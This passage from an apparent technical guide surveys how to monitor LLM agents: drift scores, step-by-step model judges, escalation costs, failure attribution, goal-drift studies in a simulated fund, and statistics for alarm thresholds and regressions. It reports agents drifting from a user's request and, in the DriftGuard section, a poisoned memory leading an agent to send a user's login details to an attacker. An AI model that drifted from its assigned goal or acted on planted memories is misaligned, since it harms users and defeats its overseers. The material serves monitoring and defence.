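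The Intent Drift Score covers the whole conversation. *Towards Trajectory-Level Alignment*, a 2025 NeurIPS workshop paper, describes it as combining semantic, structural and temporal signals. The time needed to compute it is proportional to the length of the text, even for contexts of a million tokens. On dialogue and planning benchmarks, the score correlated with human ratings at more than 0.82 and detected drift earlier than measures of word overlap.

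That correlation is encouraging, but it does not measure recall or the false-alarm rate. The score also cannot fall as the run continues. This makes alarms stable, but an agent that takes a short detour and returns to its task keeps the higher score.

Embeddings may be better suited to detecting that work has stopped changing. *Semantic Early-Stopping for Iterative LLM Agent Loops* (Shrivastava, 2026) studies pairs of agents in which one writes a draft and the other criticises it. The harness compares the embeddings of successive drafts and ends the loop when their meaning has stayed almost the same for several rounds and their measured quality has stopped improving. Comparing the exact text would not reveal that the meaning has stayed the same, because each draft is worded differently. The quality condition matters because correcting one wrong number can improve a draft while barely changing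 its embedding.

### Judges that read every step

A model judge can work out that a list of region codes helps to explain a wrong tax rate. AgentForesight, a monitor for groups of cooperating agents, uses a model with 7 billion parameters to audit every prefix of a run. Dubey quotes an Exact-F1 score of 66.44 out of 100 for this auditor on AFTraj-2K, a dataset that AgentForesight's developers released, and concedes that the statistical monitor does not match it. An F1 score does not show how many healthy runs the auditor would interrupt.

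*Sentry* (Ji, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compared AgentForesight with other systems that intervene when an agent gets into trouble. All methods used Qwen3.5-9B. With AgentForesight, the agent solved 24% of coding tasks, up from 20% without it. Its scores on two sets of web tasks barely changed, and its test pass rate on AppWorld fell from 25.6% to 24.2%. These scores also depend on how the system responds to an alarm, so they are only indirect evidence of how well AgentForesight detects trouble.

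Ji and colleagues' own system, Sentry, gives its judge the user's objective, the current action and the five latest rounds of reasoning, action and observation. Sentry first checks that the environment can execute the action. If it can, Sentry looks for a lack of progress, such as stalling or repetition, and for reasoning that is unsupported by the observations or does not match the action.

Reading the content helps the judge with cases that a fixed rule gets wrong. On the shopping benchmark WebShop, a rule that warned the agent when a page had not changed resolved a search loop. In a later task, the same warning fired after the agent had correctly selected product options, because selecting options also leaves the page unchanged. The agent then left the page and lost its selections.

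In a sample of 200 five-step windows, human annotators agreed with 86.0% of Sentry's decisions on whether to intervene. The sample mixed windows where Sentry had intervened with similar ones where it had not, so the agreement rate does not measure recall or false alarms in normal use. The annotators rated 85.8% of 113 interventions as helpful. Unnecessary interventions can make the agent perform worse. The average WebShop reward fell from 0.170 for the agent alone to 0.136 when a version of the system intervened without checking whether the agent needed help.

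Sentry's two failure categories do not fully cover goal drift. In the invoice run, the agent makes steady progress on its list of discounts and bases the list on real data. A judge given the user's objective could detect that the agent's work doesn't match it, but only if instructed to check for a mismatch.

### A monitor built around the user's request

He and colleagues designed their monitor, RGE, for this kind of drift. The name stands for role, goal and evidence. It works in four stages:

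1. Before the run, a model lists what the task requires and what evidence would show that each item is complete. For the invoice, the list would include finding the cause and correcting the VAT.
2. After each step, a model fills in a structured form. It records whether the action fits the agent's role, which subgoal it serves, what evidence supports it and whether it widens the task.
3. Ordinary code updates the list of completed items and calculates three deviations between 0 and 1, written *r* for role, *g* for goal and *e* for evidence.
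4. The code combines the deviations, adds them up over time and decides whether to raise an alarm.

The combined deviation at step *t* is

*u_t* = α_*r* *r_t* + α_*g* *g_t* + α_*e* *e_t* + 0.25 φ_*t*

The three weights α add up to 1. The last term applies only if all three deviations exceed 0.4, and φ is then the geometric mean of the amounts above 0.4, each divided by 0.6. Suppose the weights are equal and all three deviations are 0.7. The weighted average is 0.7 and φ is 0.3/0.6 = 0.5, so *u* is 0.825. The last term makes the monitor more sensitive when an agent is moderately off course in all three respects.

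A second value carries older deviations forward: *s_t* = γ *s*_{*t*−1} + *u_t*. The monitor raises an alarm when either value crosses its threshold, or when the recent trend meets other rules for intervening. If γ is 0.8, a constant deviation of 0.1 makes *s* level off at 0.5. A slow drift that stays small enough will therefore never trigger this part of the alarm, much as CUSUM does not accumulate surprises smaller than its allowance.

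Because ordinary code makes the final decision, an operator can trace an alarm to the form entries that caused it. The monitor still needs a model call at every step, plus one before the run. The test runs averaged 7.9 steps, so a typical run took about nine calls.

He and colleagues tested RGE on desktop tasks, questions about company reports and queries of medical records. They started with 80 healthy runs and created 81 variants that strayed from the task at a known step. With GPT-4o or Qwen3.5-9B filling in the forms, the monitor's F1 score exceeded 93% on all three benchmarks, and it flagged at most 4.2% of healthy runs on any benchmark. Each benchmark had so few healthy runs that one false alarm changes that rate by about four percentage points.

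The monitor's score does depend on the request. When the researchers kept a run unchanged but paired it with a different task, the score almost always rose (AUROC of 0.96 to above 0.99 with Qwen3.5-9B). However, they built the drifting runs around the same three categories that the monitor uses, so results could be worse on drift that occurs naturally.

Another 87 variants looked consistent with the task throughout but left required work undone, relied on weak evidence or continued after the task was complete. F1 scores on these variants ranged from 0% to 98.4% across benchmarks and models, with a median of 18.2%. The best results came from desktop tasks, where a changed setting or saved file usually shows that the work is finished. When an agent only reads reports or records, rereading a passage can be careful checking or pointless delay, and the log looks much the same either way. He and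 colleagues argue that changing the threshold cannot solve this, because the environment does not expose the missing evidence.

### A measured judge

Researchers often assume an accurate judge when they simulate monitoring systems. Dubey first assumed a judge that detects 90% of failures and wrongly flags 2% of healthy cases, then measured how Gemini 2.5 Flash performed as the judge on 161 different prompts from recorded runs.

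| | Assumed | Measured | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 90% | 54.8% | 44% to 65% |
| False-alarm rate | 2% | 5.2% | 2.0% to 13% |

The average doesn't show how much the judge's performance varied by type of failure. The judge caught all 21 cases of goal drift but only 18% of the cases with corrupted content. A false figure in a plausible document is harder to notice than an abrupt change of subject, which is obvious to a reader who has the request. On the same dataset, Dubey's statistical monitor caught every case of corrupted content, although it did much worse with corruption on other datasets.

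A current model might do better, but the result is a good reason to test a judge on labelled cases from the operator's own agent, separately for each type of failure. False alarms also add up when the judge runs at every step. If the false alarm rate is 5.2% per step and errors are independent, 66% of healthy 20-step runs would have at least one false alarm. The actual share is probably lower, because errors tend to cluster in the same runs.

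### Escalation from a cheap check to a judge

In escalation, a cheap check runs all the time and passes suspicious cases to a judge. If the cheap check costs *c* per case, the judge costs *J* and the cheap check passes on a share *q* of all cases, then

average cost = *c* + *qJ*

The combined recall of the trigger and judge is the trigger's recall multiplied by the judge's recall on the failures it receives. It cannot exceed the trigger's recall, because failures the trigger misses never reach the judge.

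In an invented example, 100 of 1,000 runs fail. A free trigger flags 70 of the failing runs and 90 of the healthy ones, so *q* is 16%. The judge costs $0.40 per reading and is as accurate on flagged runs as on any others.

| Method | Failing runs flagged | Healthy runs flagged | Judge's cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger alone | 70 | 90 | $0 |
| Judge reads every run | 55 | 47 | $400 |
| Judge reads flagged runs, measured rates | 38 | 5 | $64 |
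| Judge reads flagged runs, assumed rates | 63 | 2 | $64 |

Escalation removes most false alarms at a modest cost. With the measured judge, it also discards almost half of the trigger's correct alarms.

The loss can be greater if the two checks detect different kinds of failure. Suppose 50 runs drift from their goal and 50 contain corrupted content. The trigger catches 10 of the drifting runs and all the corrupted ones, while the judge catches every drifting run but only 18% of the corrupted ones. Escalation then catches 10 + 9 = 19 failures. Raising an alarm when either check fires would catch all 100, but the judge would have to read every run, and the alarms would include both checks' false alarms. Dubey's finding that the judge and the monitor miss different failures therefore supports running them side by side more than making one confirm the other.

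Dubey tested escalation only in the simulator. With the judge's assumed rates, escalation made 82% of the detections that the same judge would have made by reading every step, using 8% of the calls. With the measured rates, it made only 43% of those detections, using 6% of the calls.

A likely reason is that a judge that reads every step has several chances to detect the same failure. If errors were independent, a judge with 54.8% recall per reading would catch 98% of failures in five readings. A judge with 90% recall catches most failures in a single reading. In practice, repeated readings help less than this calculation suggests, because a judge that cannot recognise a false figure at one step will probably miss it at the next.

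### Calling the judge on a schedule or after an event

A harness can call a judge at regular intervals or only when something looks wrong. Google's Gemini CLI calls one on a schedule. In version 0.50.0, which Barbaste and colleagues examined, a model first checks for loops after 30 turns.

A proposed change to Google's code would move the first check from turn 30 to turn 40 and the default interval from 3 turns to 10. At the default interval, a 100-turn run would need 7 model checks instead of 24. The proposal also rewrites the judge's instructions. The new version leaves the detection of identical calls to the repeat counter, which uses less compute, and tells the judge to examine arguments such as file paths and line numbers. It also adds exceptions for work that applies the same operation to many files, because an agent that updates 40 files in turn could otherwise look stuck.

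In *TokenEconomizer*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) describe a controller that reduces the cost of coding agents, partly by interrupting unproductive loops. The controller calls a judge after certain events. They first examined 60 runs of Claude Code with Opus 4.8, of which 10 failed. An alarm triggered by a repeated error would have caught nine of the 10 failed runs, but it would also have flagged 36 of the 50 successful ones, a false-alarm rate of 72%. That rate is far too high for stopping runs, but acceptable for deciding when to call a judge.

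TokenEconomizer's trigger activates after repeated errors, many errors close together, or an unusually long run, meaning one with more than 1.25 times the 90th-percentile number of turns for successful runs in the same code repository. While the trigger is active, the controller waits at least five turns between calls to the judge. Each time the judge finds that the agent is making progress, this minimum wait grows by five turns, to a maximum of 20.

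The judge reads a short digest with error counts, the agent's latest 24 actions and the names of edited files. The controller normally intervenes only if the judge is at least 70% confident that the agent is stuck. The first intervention suggests a different approach, and a later one can end the run. The controller can also stop a very long run without the judge's agreement if the run meets three strict conditions for a stall.

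The judge accounted for a small part of the total work. With only the loop guard on, the controller called the judge about once every four tasks and redirected the agent in about one task in ten.

| Agent | Change in cost with the loop guard alone | Tasks solved without and with the guard |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Sonnet 5 | −7.1% | 74.7% → 76.2% |
| Claude Code with Opus 4.8 | −5.4% | 74.0% → 72.6% |

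These costs include the judge. Success changed only slightly, and in opposite directions, which suggests that the guard did not stop many runs that would have succeeded. These changes do not directly measure the judge's accuracy.

Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute use a narrower trigger when they test models. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), agents can submit up to 999 answers per task, with budgets of 5 to 30 million tokens in the main tests. An agent could use up most of this allowance by rewording the same answer, so if it submits three or more times in a row without using another tool, GPT-4o-mini checks whether the answers mean the same thing. If they do, the harness ends the run.

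A repeat counter would treat "42" and "The answer is 42" as different submissions, while the judge can recognise them as equal. Deciding whether submissions are equal is also much easier than deciding whether an agent is making progress. On FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, agents often do long calculations between answers, so the guard compares all submissions in the run, even if other tool calls come between them.

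| System | When it calls a model | What the model decides |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini CLI 0.50.0 | After 30 turns, then at intervals | Is the agent looping? |
| TokenEconomizer | After repeated or dense errors, or in an unusually long run | Is the agent stuck or making progress? |
| McFadyen and colleagues' guard | After three submissions in a row | Do the answers mean the same thing? |

A schedule limits how long a problem can go unexamined, but it uses model calls on runs that have no problem. Event triggers avoid most of these calls but miss any problem that causes no event. The invoice run causes no errors or repeated submissions, and at seven steps it ends long before Gemini CLI's first check. TokenEconomizer's judge could not detect the drift even if the controller called it, because the digest leaves out the user's request. To catch this kind of drift, an operator needs a scheduled check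 that starts early and has a model judge whether the latest work still serves the user's request.

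## Offline analysis of finished runs

After a run has ended, an analyst can assess each step using the later steps and the outcome, information a live judge doesn't have. No agent is waiting for the result, so the analysis can take hours and use cheaper batch prices. It comes too late to save that run, but it can help explain a failure, reveal a slow decline and measure what the live checks miss.

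The invoice agent from the previous section shows the benefit of analyzing a run after it finishes. It was asked to correct the VAT on invoice 1042, but it ended by saving a list of large discounts.

| What waiting adds | Question it could answer about the invoice run |
|---|---|
| The outcome | Does invoice 1042 still have the wrong VAT? |
| Later steps | Did opening invoice 1043 lead to a tax check or only to the discount search? |
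| Repeated judging | Do several readings agree on where the drift began? |
| A replay with one element changed | Does the agent still drift if invoice 1044 has no discount? |
| A human label | Would an accountant accept the discount list as useful extra work? |
| Other runs | Does the agent often abandon invoice corrections? |

A judge that reads the same run again tends to repeat its mistakes, so a different model or a person usually makes a better second reader.

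### Measuring goal drift against a baseline

In *Technical Report*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) measured goal drift by comparing runs with and without a reason to drift. The agent manages a simulated investment fund. It might be told to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invests in, while news articles and emails argue for higher profits. In some tests it must first pursue profit and then return to low emissions. The baseline agent has the same goal but starts with no investments and gets no such pressure.

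Every stock fits either the assigned goal or the competing one, so software can score the run without a judge. Drift by action depends on φ, the share of the available money that the agent puts into stocks that fit its goal:

drift by action = max(0, φ_baseline − φ_test)

If the baseline agent puts 80% of its money into such stocks and the tested agent puts in 60%, the score is 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2.

Drift by inaction applies when the agent has changed goals and still owns stocks from the earlier phase. It depends on ψ, the share of the final portfolio in stocks that fit the earlier goal:

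drift by inaction = max(0, ψ_test − ψ_baseline)

Suppose an agent puts all its new money into low-emission companies, just as the baseline agent does, but never sells its old oil shares. Those shares make up 30% of its final portfolio, compared with 5% in the baseline, so its drift by action is 0 and its drift by inaction is 0.25. A monitor that checked only the agent's purchases would miss the problem, because the agent went wrong by not selling the oil shares.

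Arike and colleagues ran each test with 20 random seeds and averaged the scores. Because negative differences count as zero, chance alone can raise the average. For example, if two pairs of runs have differences of +0.1 and −0.1, their scores are 0.1 and 0, which average 0.05 even though the agent did not drift overall. A small positive score is therefore weak evidence of drift.

Drift by inaction was consistently larger than drift by action. As the profit phase got longer, Claude 3.5 Haiku kept buying the right stocks but left more and more of the wrong ones unsold. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had no drift by action in any of the 240 runs with a change of goal. Since the best model barely drifted, Arike and colleagues advise against using the test to compare later models.

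Menon and colleagues reused the simulation in 2026 with newer models and a different score. If *A_t* is the money in stocks that fit the goal at step *t*, *M_t* the money in stocks that do not, and *T_t* the total budget, then

drift at step *t* = 0.5 − 0.5 × (*A_t* − *M_t*) / *T_t*

With $60 million in suitable stocks, $20 million in unsuitable ones and $20 million uninvested, the score is 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.3. This score can return to zero if the agent corrects its portfolio. A cumulative score would still include the earlier mistakes. Computing the portfolio score doesn't require a baseline run or later steps, so a harness could do it live if someone had already sorted the stocks into suitable and unsuitable.

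In these tests, the newer models took over from a weaker agent, GPT-4o mini, and could inherit its drift. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash generally moved even further from the goal after the takeover. In a test with a 32-step first phase, most models invested new money correctly but kept the old holdings, which is drift by inaction. Only GPT-5.1 consistently returned to a score of zero within ten steps.

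Some of this drift may come from unclear instructions. GPT-5 mini corrected its portfolio reliably only when the prompt stated that the budget included stocks it already held. In the takeover test under pressure, all models continued the same GPT-4o mini run, with ten seeds per model, so the test does not show how often a typical history causes drift.

### Finding the step that caused a failure

Actions in real tasks rarely fall into two groups as neatly as they do in the fund example. More often, an analyst starts with a failed run and wants to know where it went wrong. Finding that point is called fault location, or failure attribution. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) defines the target as the earliest step whose error ultimately causes the failure. Step accuracy is the share of runs in which a method identifies that step. When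 several agents work together, agent accuracy is the share of runs in which the method identifies the right agent. If a planning agent acts at steps 1, 4 and 7 and makes its mistake at step 4, a method that picks step 7 identifies the right agent but the wrong step.

In 2025, Zhang and colleagues introduced Who&When, a benchmark of failure logs from 127 multi-agent systems in which experts labeled the decisive step. According to *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), their best method identified the right agent in 53.5% of cases and the right step in only 14.2%. Some methods did worse than random guessing. Results also vary with the data. Naagarajan and Streif quote step accuracies of 25.5% and 8.8% for the benchmark's two parts.

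The last visible error is often a poor guide to what caused a failure. If the invoice agent copied a wrong region code at step 3 and the tax tool rejected it at step 9, fixing the tax tool would not help.

*Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) describes three ways Who&When uses a model to find the step containing the mistake. The model can read the whole run at once, go through it step by step, or do a binary search, repeatedly choosing the half that contains the mistake. A binary search of a 64-step run takes six choices, all of which must be right. If each choice is independently right 90% of the time, the search finds the step in 53% of runs.

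Newer methods give the judge more help or use a language model for less of the work. AgentRx, also described in *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment*, has a model write conditions that a correct run should meet, checks every step against them, and gives the judge a list of violations. *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) has a model build a graph of the run, which a second stage checks for errors. A reader then follows the graph and looks up the original log entries as needed. *StepFinder* (2026) uses a language model only to turn the text of each step into numbers, and a separate model scores the steps. The paper reports significantly better results on Who&When than methods that rely on a language model to find the step, at much lower cost.

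Labelled examples are hard to get because identifying the decisive step can take expert knowledge and experts may disagree. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) therefore tries to learn from failed runs that have no step labels.

High step accuracy can also come from a bias in the data. Naagarajan and Streif warn that the labelled step can be guessed from its position, and they report each method's gain over a baseline that uses position alone. If 20% of the labelled mistakes were at step 1, always answering "step 1" would beat the 14.2% result without reading the runs. StepFinder gives early steps more weight by design, so its advantage over other methods may partly reflect where mistakes tend to occur in this benchmark.

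Some failures have no single decisive step. For example, a vague request, a misleading document and a careless reading may all have been necessary for the wrong result. At its current accuracy, fault location is best used to suggest a few steps for a person to read, and a developer should confirm the cause before changing the agent.

### Changing one memory and replaying the run

One way to confirm a cause is to remove it and see whether the failure disappears. *DriftGuard* (Pan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applies this test to an agent's memory, the notes it keeps from earlier sessions and retrieves for new tasks. A false or malicious note can mislead the agent long after it enters memory.

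In one example, an agent retrieves five memories before it books a flight. One is harmless but looks suspicious to text-based measures. Another looks routine but contains an attacker's payment address, and the agent sends the user's login details there. Changing the suspicious-looking memory makes no difference, while changing the routine-looking one prevents the leak.

The offline part of DriftGuard tests each memory in five steps:

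1. Restore the agent, its tools and its environment to their state just before an action.
2. Continue the run to the end with the original memories.
3. Have a model rewrite one memory, removing any suspected harmful instruction but keeping the useful facts. Continue from the same restored state with the same random seed.
4. Compare the two endings.
5. Repeat the comparison three times and take the majority result.

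The comparison has four yes-or-no measures: whether the next action changed, whether a successful attack stopped, whether a rule violation stopped, and whether a failed task succeeded. Both continuations have the same starting point and settings, so a consistent difference is good evidence that the memory caused it. The repetitions reduce the influence of chance, such as changes in the order of the memories.

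This takes a lot of computation. With four memories, each comparison round needs one original continuation and four altered ones, so three rounds need 15 continuations for a single action. A run with ten actions needs 150.

DriftGuard therefore runs replays only offline and uses the results to train a 7-billion-parameter model for live checks. Before each action, this model reads the request, the history and the retrieved memories, and predicts the answers to the four questions. If any probability reaches the threshold, GPT-5.6 Sol rewrites that memory before the agent uses it. This adds an average of 1.52 seconds per task, about 80% of it for rewriting. Live replays would take about 20 times as long.

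The table gives the share of harmful memories that each method caught when it was allowed to wrongly flag 10% of the harmless ones. The agent was GPT-5.6 Luna.

| Benchmark | DriftGuard's trained model | Claude Opus 5 with examples in its prompt |
|---|---|---|
| MINJA | 67% | 53% |
| AgentPoison | 73% | 56% |
| MPBench | 55% | 40% |

Only about 4% of the memories on MPBench were harmful, so at these rates about 19% of the flagged memories would be harmful. A false alarm here only causes an unnecessary rewrite, but the same flags would be a poor basis for stopping runs. In live tests on another benchmark with dormant malicious memories, the attack success rate fell from 77% to 3%, and task success rose from 12% to 56%.

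Changing one memory at a time can miss causes that work together. If two memories contain the same false payment address, changing either one leaves the other in place, so neither would appear to be a cause in the replay. Pan, Chen and colleagues also caution that rewriting may not be safe against new kinds of attack.

### Which measures need a judge

Studies of coding agents show that analysts can learn a lot from stored runs without a model judge. Bouzenia and Pradel (2025), in *Understanding Software Engineering Agents*, examined 120 runs by three agents, totalling 2,822 steps. Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Model Behavior Through Agent Trajectories*, analysed about 154,000 runs by 38 models.

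| Measure | Method | Study |
|---|---|---|
| Steps and tokens | Counting | Bouzenia and Pradel |
| Common sequences of four actions | People and scripts sort the actions into types, then a script counts | Bouzenia and Pradel |
| Whether an action matches the stated reasoning | People label each step | Bouzenia and Pradel |
| Tokens and response times | Counting | Gupta and colleagues |
| The purpose of a tool call | Model judge | Gupta and colleagues |
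| Whether an error is genuine | Model judge | Gupta and colleagues |
| Distance from a correct fix | Replay of the edits and comparison with known fixes | Gupta and colleagues |

Failed runs of RepairAgent, one of the three agents, averaged 40 steps, compared with 22 for successful ones. But failed and successful runs of another agent, AutoCodeRover, were about equally long on average, so a step limit based on RepairAgent's runs would not work for it. Repeated actions were more common in failed runs of all three agents.

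Finding mismatches between an agent's reasoning and its actions requires someone to interpret the text. For example, an agent may write that it will run the tests for a bug and then run unrelated ones. Bouzenia and Pradel found at least one mismatch in 12 of 30 failed RepairAgent runs and in 1 of 10 successful ones. But the failed runs were almost twice as long, so they had more opportunities for a mismatch. The rates per step were 1.4% and 0.8%, a much smaller difference, and ten successful runs are too few to measure it precisely.

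Gupta and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.6 to label the tool calls. They gave the model the surrounding steps, so it could distinguish commands run to explore the code from commands run to test a fix. It also corrected the error counts. A text search that finds no match returns an error code even though the search worked, and a test that fails before the fix may be the intended result. There were substantially fewer genuine errors than in the raw count, so a live error counter that relies on these codes will overcount them.

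Their measure of progress needs no judge, but it does need correct answers. It compares the agent's changes to the code with those in known fixes:

distance = 1 − (matching changes / changes in the closest known fix)

In one run, the fix consisted of eight changes, each an added or deleted line. After successive edits, the agent had made two, four and then all eight of them, so its distance from the fix fell from 1 to 0.75, 0.5 and 0. Backtracking is the current distance minus the lowest distance so far. If the agent had undone two changes after making four, the distance would have risen from 0.5 to 0.75, and backtracking would have been 0.25.

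For two of the benchmarks, Gupta and colleagues had 105 attempts at each task and used the successful ones as the known fixes. If no attempt had succeeded, they used the official fix. A correct solution unlike any of these would still seem far from correct. An operator could not use the measure live on new tasks, because those tasks have no known fixes yet.

Models with equal success rates worked in different ways. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved the same share of SWE-bench Verified, but Gemini backtracked three times as much. Backtracking isn't necessarily a fault, since in one run Gemini deliberately undid a change and discovered a second bug. *TIDE* measures speed by averaging, over all steps, the share of tasks solved so far. DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro both solved 80.7% of ALFWorld tasks, but Gemini solved them sooner, so its average was 62.9%, compared with 59.0% for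 DeepSeek.

Ye, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *CARE-PO*, compared a judge with a counting rule on GAIA, a set of research tasks that require several tools. The judge, which had the correct answer and the whole run, marked 61% of the tool calls by a 9-billion-parameter agent as removable, meaning the agent could have skipped them or merged them with neighbouring calls. The rule flagged calls that used the same tool as an earlier call, with nearly the same arguments and result.

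The rule flagged 1,307 of the 7,964 calls made by this agent and two versions of it trained to make fewer calls. The judge considered 99.8% of the flagged calls removable, but the rule missed many others. Even if every flagged call had come from the original agent, the rule would have found only about half of that agent's removable calls.

Ignoring a useful clue was the most damaging kind of waste and the hardest to count. In an earlier set of 183 wasteful runs, 74% of those where the agent ignored a useful clue ended in a wrong answer, compared with 68% of those with repeated calls. In one 20-call run, a link to a table with the needed data appeared in six sets of search results, but the agent never opened it. A repeat counter cannot detect an unopened link, and even a live judge may miss its importance without access to the answer.

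### Comparing tool use across versions

To check whether an agent has changed over weeks, an operator can use a chi-squared test to compare how often it used each tool in two periods. The test checks whether the counts differ more than chance would explain.

| Tool | Calls in March | Calls in April |
|---|---|---|
| Read | 400 | 440 |
| Search | 200 | 240 |
| Edit | 250 | 210 |
| Test | 150 | 110 |
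| Total | 1,000 | 1,000 |

Because the March and April totals are equal, each tool contributes (March − April)² / (March + April). For tests, that is 40² / 260, or 6.2. The four contributions add up to 15.2, well above the 7.8 needed for significance at the 5% level.

This assumes all 2,000 calls are independent, but calls from the same run usually resemble each other. Suppose each month's calls come from 50 runs of 20 calls, with a correlation of 0.1 between calls in a run. The variance is then 1 + 19 × 0.1 = 2.9 times as large, and dividing 15.2 by 2.9 gives 5.2, which is no longer significant. An analyst can avoid this mistake by resampling whole runs instead of single calls.

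The sizes of the samples used to set an alert threshold also matter. *Recursive Governance* (Nila Narayanan and Nagaraj, 2026) proposes a monitor for agents at financial institutions that compares the average embedding of an agent's written reasoning in 500 approved runs with the average in its latest 100. Even for a healthy agent, the two averages differ a little by chance, and the threshold has to allow for this. Splitting the 500 approved runs in half and comparing the halves underestimates the chance variation, which is proportional to 1/250 + 1/250 = 0.008 between the halves but 1/500 + 1/100 = 0.012 in the real comparison. In the paper's simulation, a threshold based on equal halves flagged about 90% of healthy agents in the highest risk group, instead of the intended 5%.

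To set the threshold, the analyst imitates the real comparison by repeatedly drawing one sample of 500 and one of 100 from the approved runs, with replacement. The threshold is the distance that only 5% of these pairs exceed. In the simulation, all ten healthy agents passed and all seven altered ones exceeded the threshold. The embeddings were artificial and the alterations large, so the test supports the calibration method but not any particular detection rate.

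Nila Narayanan and Nagaraj discard the baseline whenever the underlying model changes. The operator should still keep the old runs, since they are the only record of how the agent behaved before the update.

A change in tool use is a reason to check the outcomes. It does not mean that the agent has got worse, since the coding studies show that different habits can lead to the same success rate.

### How many runs reveal a fall from 90% to 87%

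Suppose an agent succeeds in 90% of runs before an update and 87% after it. To have an 80% chance of detecting this fall with a two-sided test at the 5% level, the operator needs approximately

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

runs of each version. Here *n* = 7.84 × (0.0900 + 0.1131) / 0.0009, or about 1,770. At 100 runs a day, collecting enough runs of the new version would take almost 18 days. Detecting a fall half as large, from 90% to 88.5%, would take about 6,700 runs of each version.

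Small samples can easily mislead. With 200 runs of each version, a measured fall of 3 points has a 95% confidence interval of about plus or minus 6 points, so the true change could be anywhere from a fall of 9 points to a rise of 3.

Running both versions on the same tasks requires fewer runs, because differences in task difficulty cancel out. Only tasks that one version solves and the other fails provide evidence of a change. If 5% of tasks succeed only with the old version and 2% only with the new one, about 610 tasks are enough, or 1,220 runs instead of 3,540. However, the operator needs a copy of the environment where agents can safely repeat tasks such as paying refunds.

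Rerunning the same tasks also rules out a change in what users ask for as the cause of a lower success rate. Suppose an agent solves 94% of easy tasks and 54% of hard ones. If the share of hard tasks rises from 10% to 17.5%, its overall success rate falls from 90% to 87%, although the agent has not changed. If reruns are impossible, the operator can at least compare success rates for each type of task separately.

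### The Agent Stability Index

Some operators may want a single number that summarizes all of this. *Agent Drift* (Rath, 2026) proposes the Agent Stability Index for groups of cooperating agents. The index combines 12 measures in four categories, and each measure ranges from 0 to 1, where 1 means perfect stability.

| Category | Weight | Measures |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency of responses | 0.30 | Meaning of outputs, reasoning paths, confidence |
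| Tool use | 0.25 | Choice of tools, their order, their arguments |
| Coordination | 0.25 | Agreement, efficiency of handoffs, keeping to roles |
| Limits on behaviour | 0.20 | Output length, new kinds of error, human interventions |

An agent's first 20 interactions serve as its baseline. The index covers a moving window of 50 interactions and signals drift when it stays below 0.75 for three windows in a row. Most of the measures of tool use need only logs and arithmetic, but comparing outputs requires embeddings.

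Combining the measures can hide a serious problem. If the tool-use score fell to 0 and everything else stayed at 1, the index would be 0.30 + 0.25 + 0.20 = 0.75, which is not below the threshold, so it would not signal drift. Human interventions, which Rath calls the ultimate sign of drift, make up only about 7% of the index. An operator who uses the index should also watch the 12 measures separately.

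The index is so far only a proposal. The study simulated all 847 workflows, including the human interventions. Task success was 87.3% for stable systems and 50.6% for drifting ones, but this difference depends on how Rath modelled drift. The study doesn't show how often real agents drift or whether the index would detect it.

### Sampling runs that no check flagged

Estimating a success rate requires knowing which runs failed. If no automatic test exists, people or model judges have to review a sample. Failures are more common among the runs that live checks flagged, but reviewing only those runs leaves out every failure that the checks missed.

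In an invented example, 500 of 10,000 runs fail. A live check has a recall of 40% and a false-alarm rate of 5%.

| | Failing runs | Healthy runs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 200 | 475 | 675 |
| Not flagged | 300 | 9,025 | 9,325 |

A team that reviews all 675 flagged runs will learn that 30% of the alarms are right, but nothing about the 300 failures the check missed. If the check's recall fell to 20%, the team would find 100 failures instead of 200 and might conclude that the agent had improved.

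To estimate what the check misses, the team can review a random sample of the unflagged runs. A sample of 300 would contain about 10 failures, or 3.3%, which suggests that the check missed about 310 failures in all. The estimated recall is then 200 / (200 + 310), or 39%. With only 10 failures in the sample, the 95% confidence interval for recall is wide, from about 26% to 54%, but it rules out a recall of 80%.

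The team must weight the two groups by their sizes. Adding them together gives 210 failures in 975 reviewed runs, or 22%, when the true rate is 5%. The weighted estimate is (200 + 310) / 10,000, or 5.1%. If the team later uses the reviewed runs to refit a live monitor, it should keep a record of how it chose each one.

Random samples often miss rare failures. If one run in 1,000 deletes a customer's data, a random sample of 300 runs has a 26% chance of including such a run. The team should therefore also search all the logs for deletions and review those runs separately.

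## Setting alarm thresholds and choosing a response

A monitor produces a score or a pattern match, and the operator has to decide how strong that evidence must be to raise an alarm and what the harness should do in response. These choices depend on each other, because a false alarm does almost no harm if it only adds a log entry, but can throw away a task that was about to succeed if it stops the run.

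### How false alarms add up

If a check wrongly fires on 1% of healthy steps, independently each time, the chance of at least one false alarm in *n* steps is 1 − 0.99^*n*. For a run of 100 steps, that is about 63%.

| Steps in a healthy run | False alarm on 1% of steps | False alarm on 0.1% of steps |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% of runs | 1% of runs |
| 100 | 63% | 10% |
| 500 | 99% | 39% |

To flag only 5% of healthy 100-step runs, the check can fire on about 0.05% of healthy steps. If these false alarms cluster in the same runs, fewer runs are flagged. The share of healthy runs flagged can never exceed the average false-alarm rate per step times the number of steps.

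False alarms also add up across detectors. Five detectors that each flag 5% of healthy runs will together flag about 23% of them if their errors are independent, and at most 25% in any case.

Dubey avoids the calculation by setting the threshold from the highest score in each healthy run, but this works only if future runs are about as long. *Detecting Object Tracking Failure via Sequential Hypothesis Testing* (2026), a computer vision paper, describes the e-process, a tool that allows continuous monitoring. It works like the capital of a bettor who starts with 1 and bets at every step that something is wrong, at odds that are fair or unfavourable if the run is healthy. The chance that the capital ever reaches 20 in a healthy run is then at most 1 in 20, so an alarm level of 20 keeps the false-alarm rate at or below 5% for the whole run.

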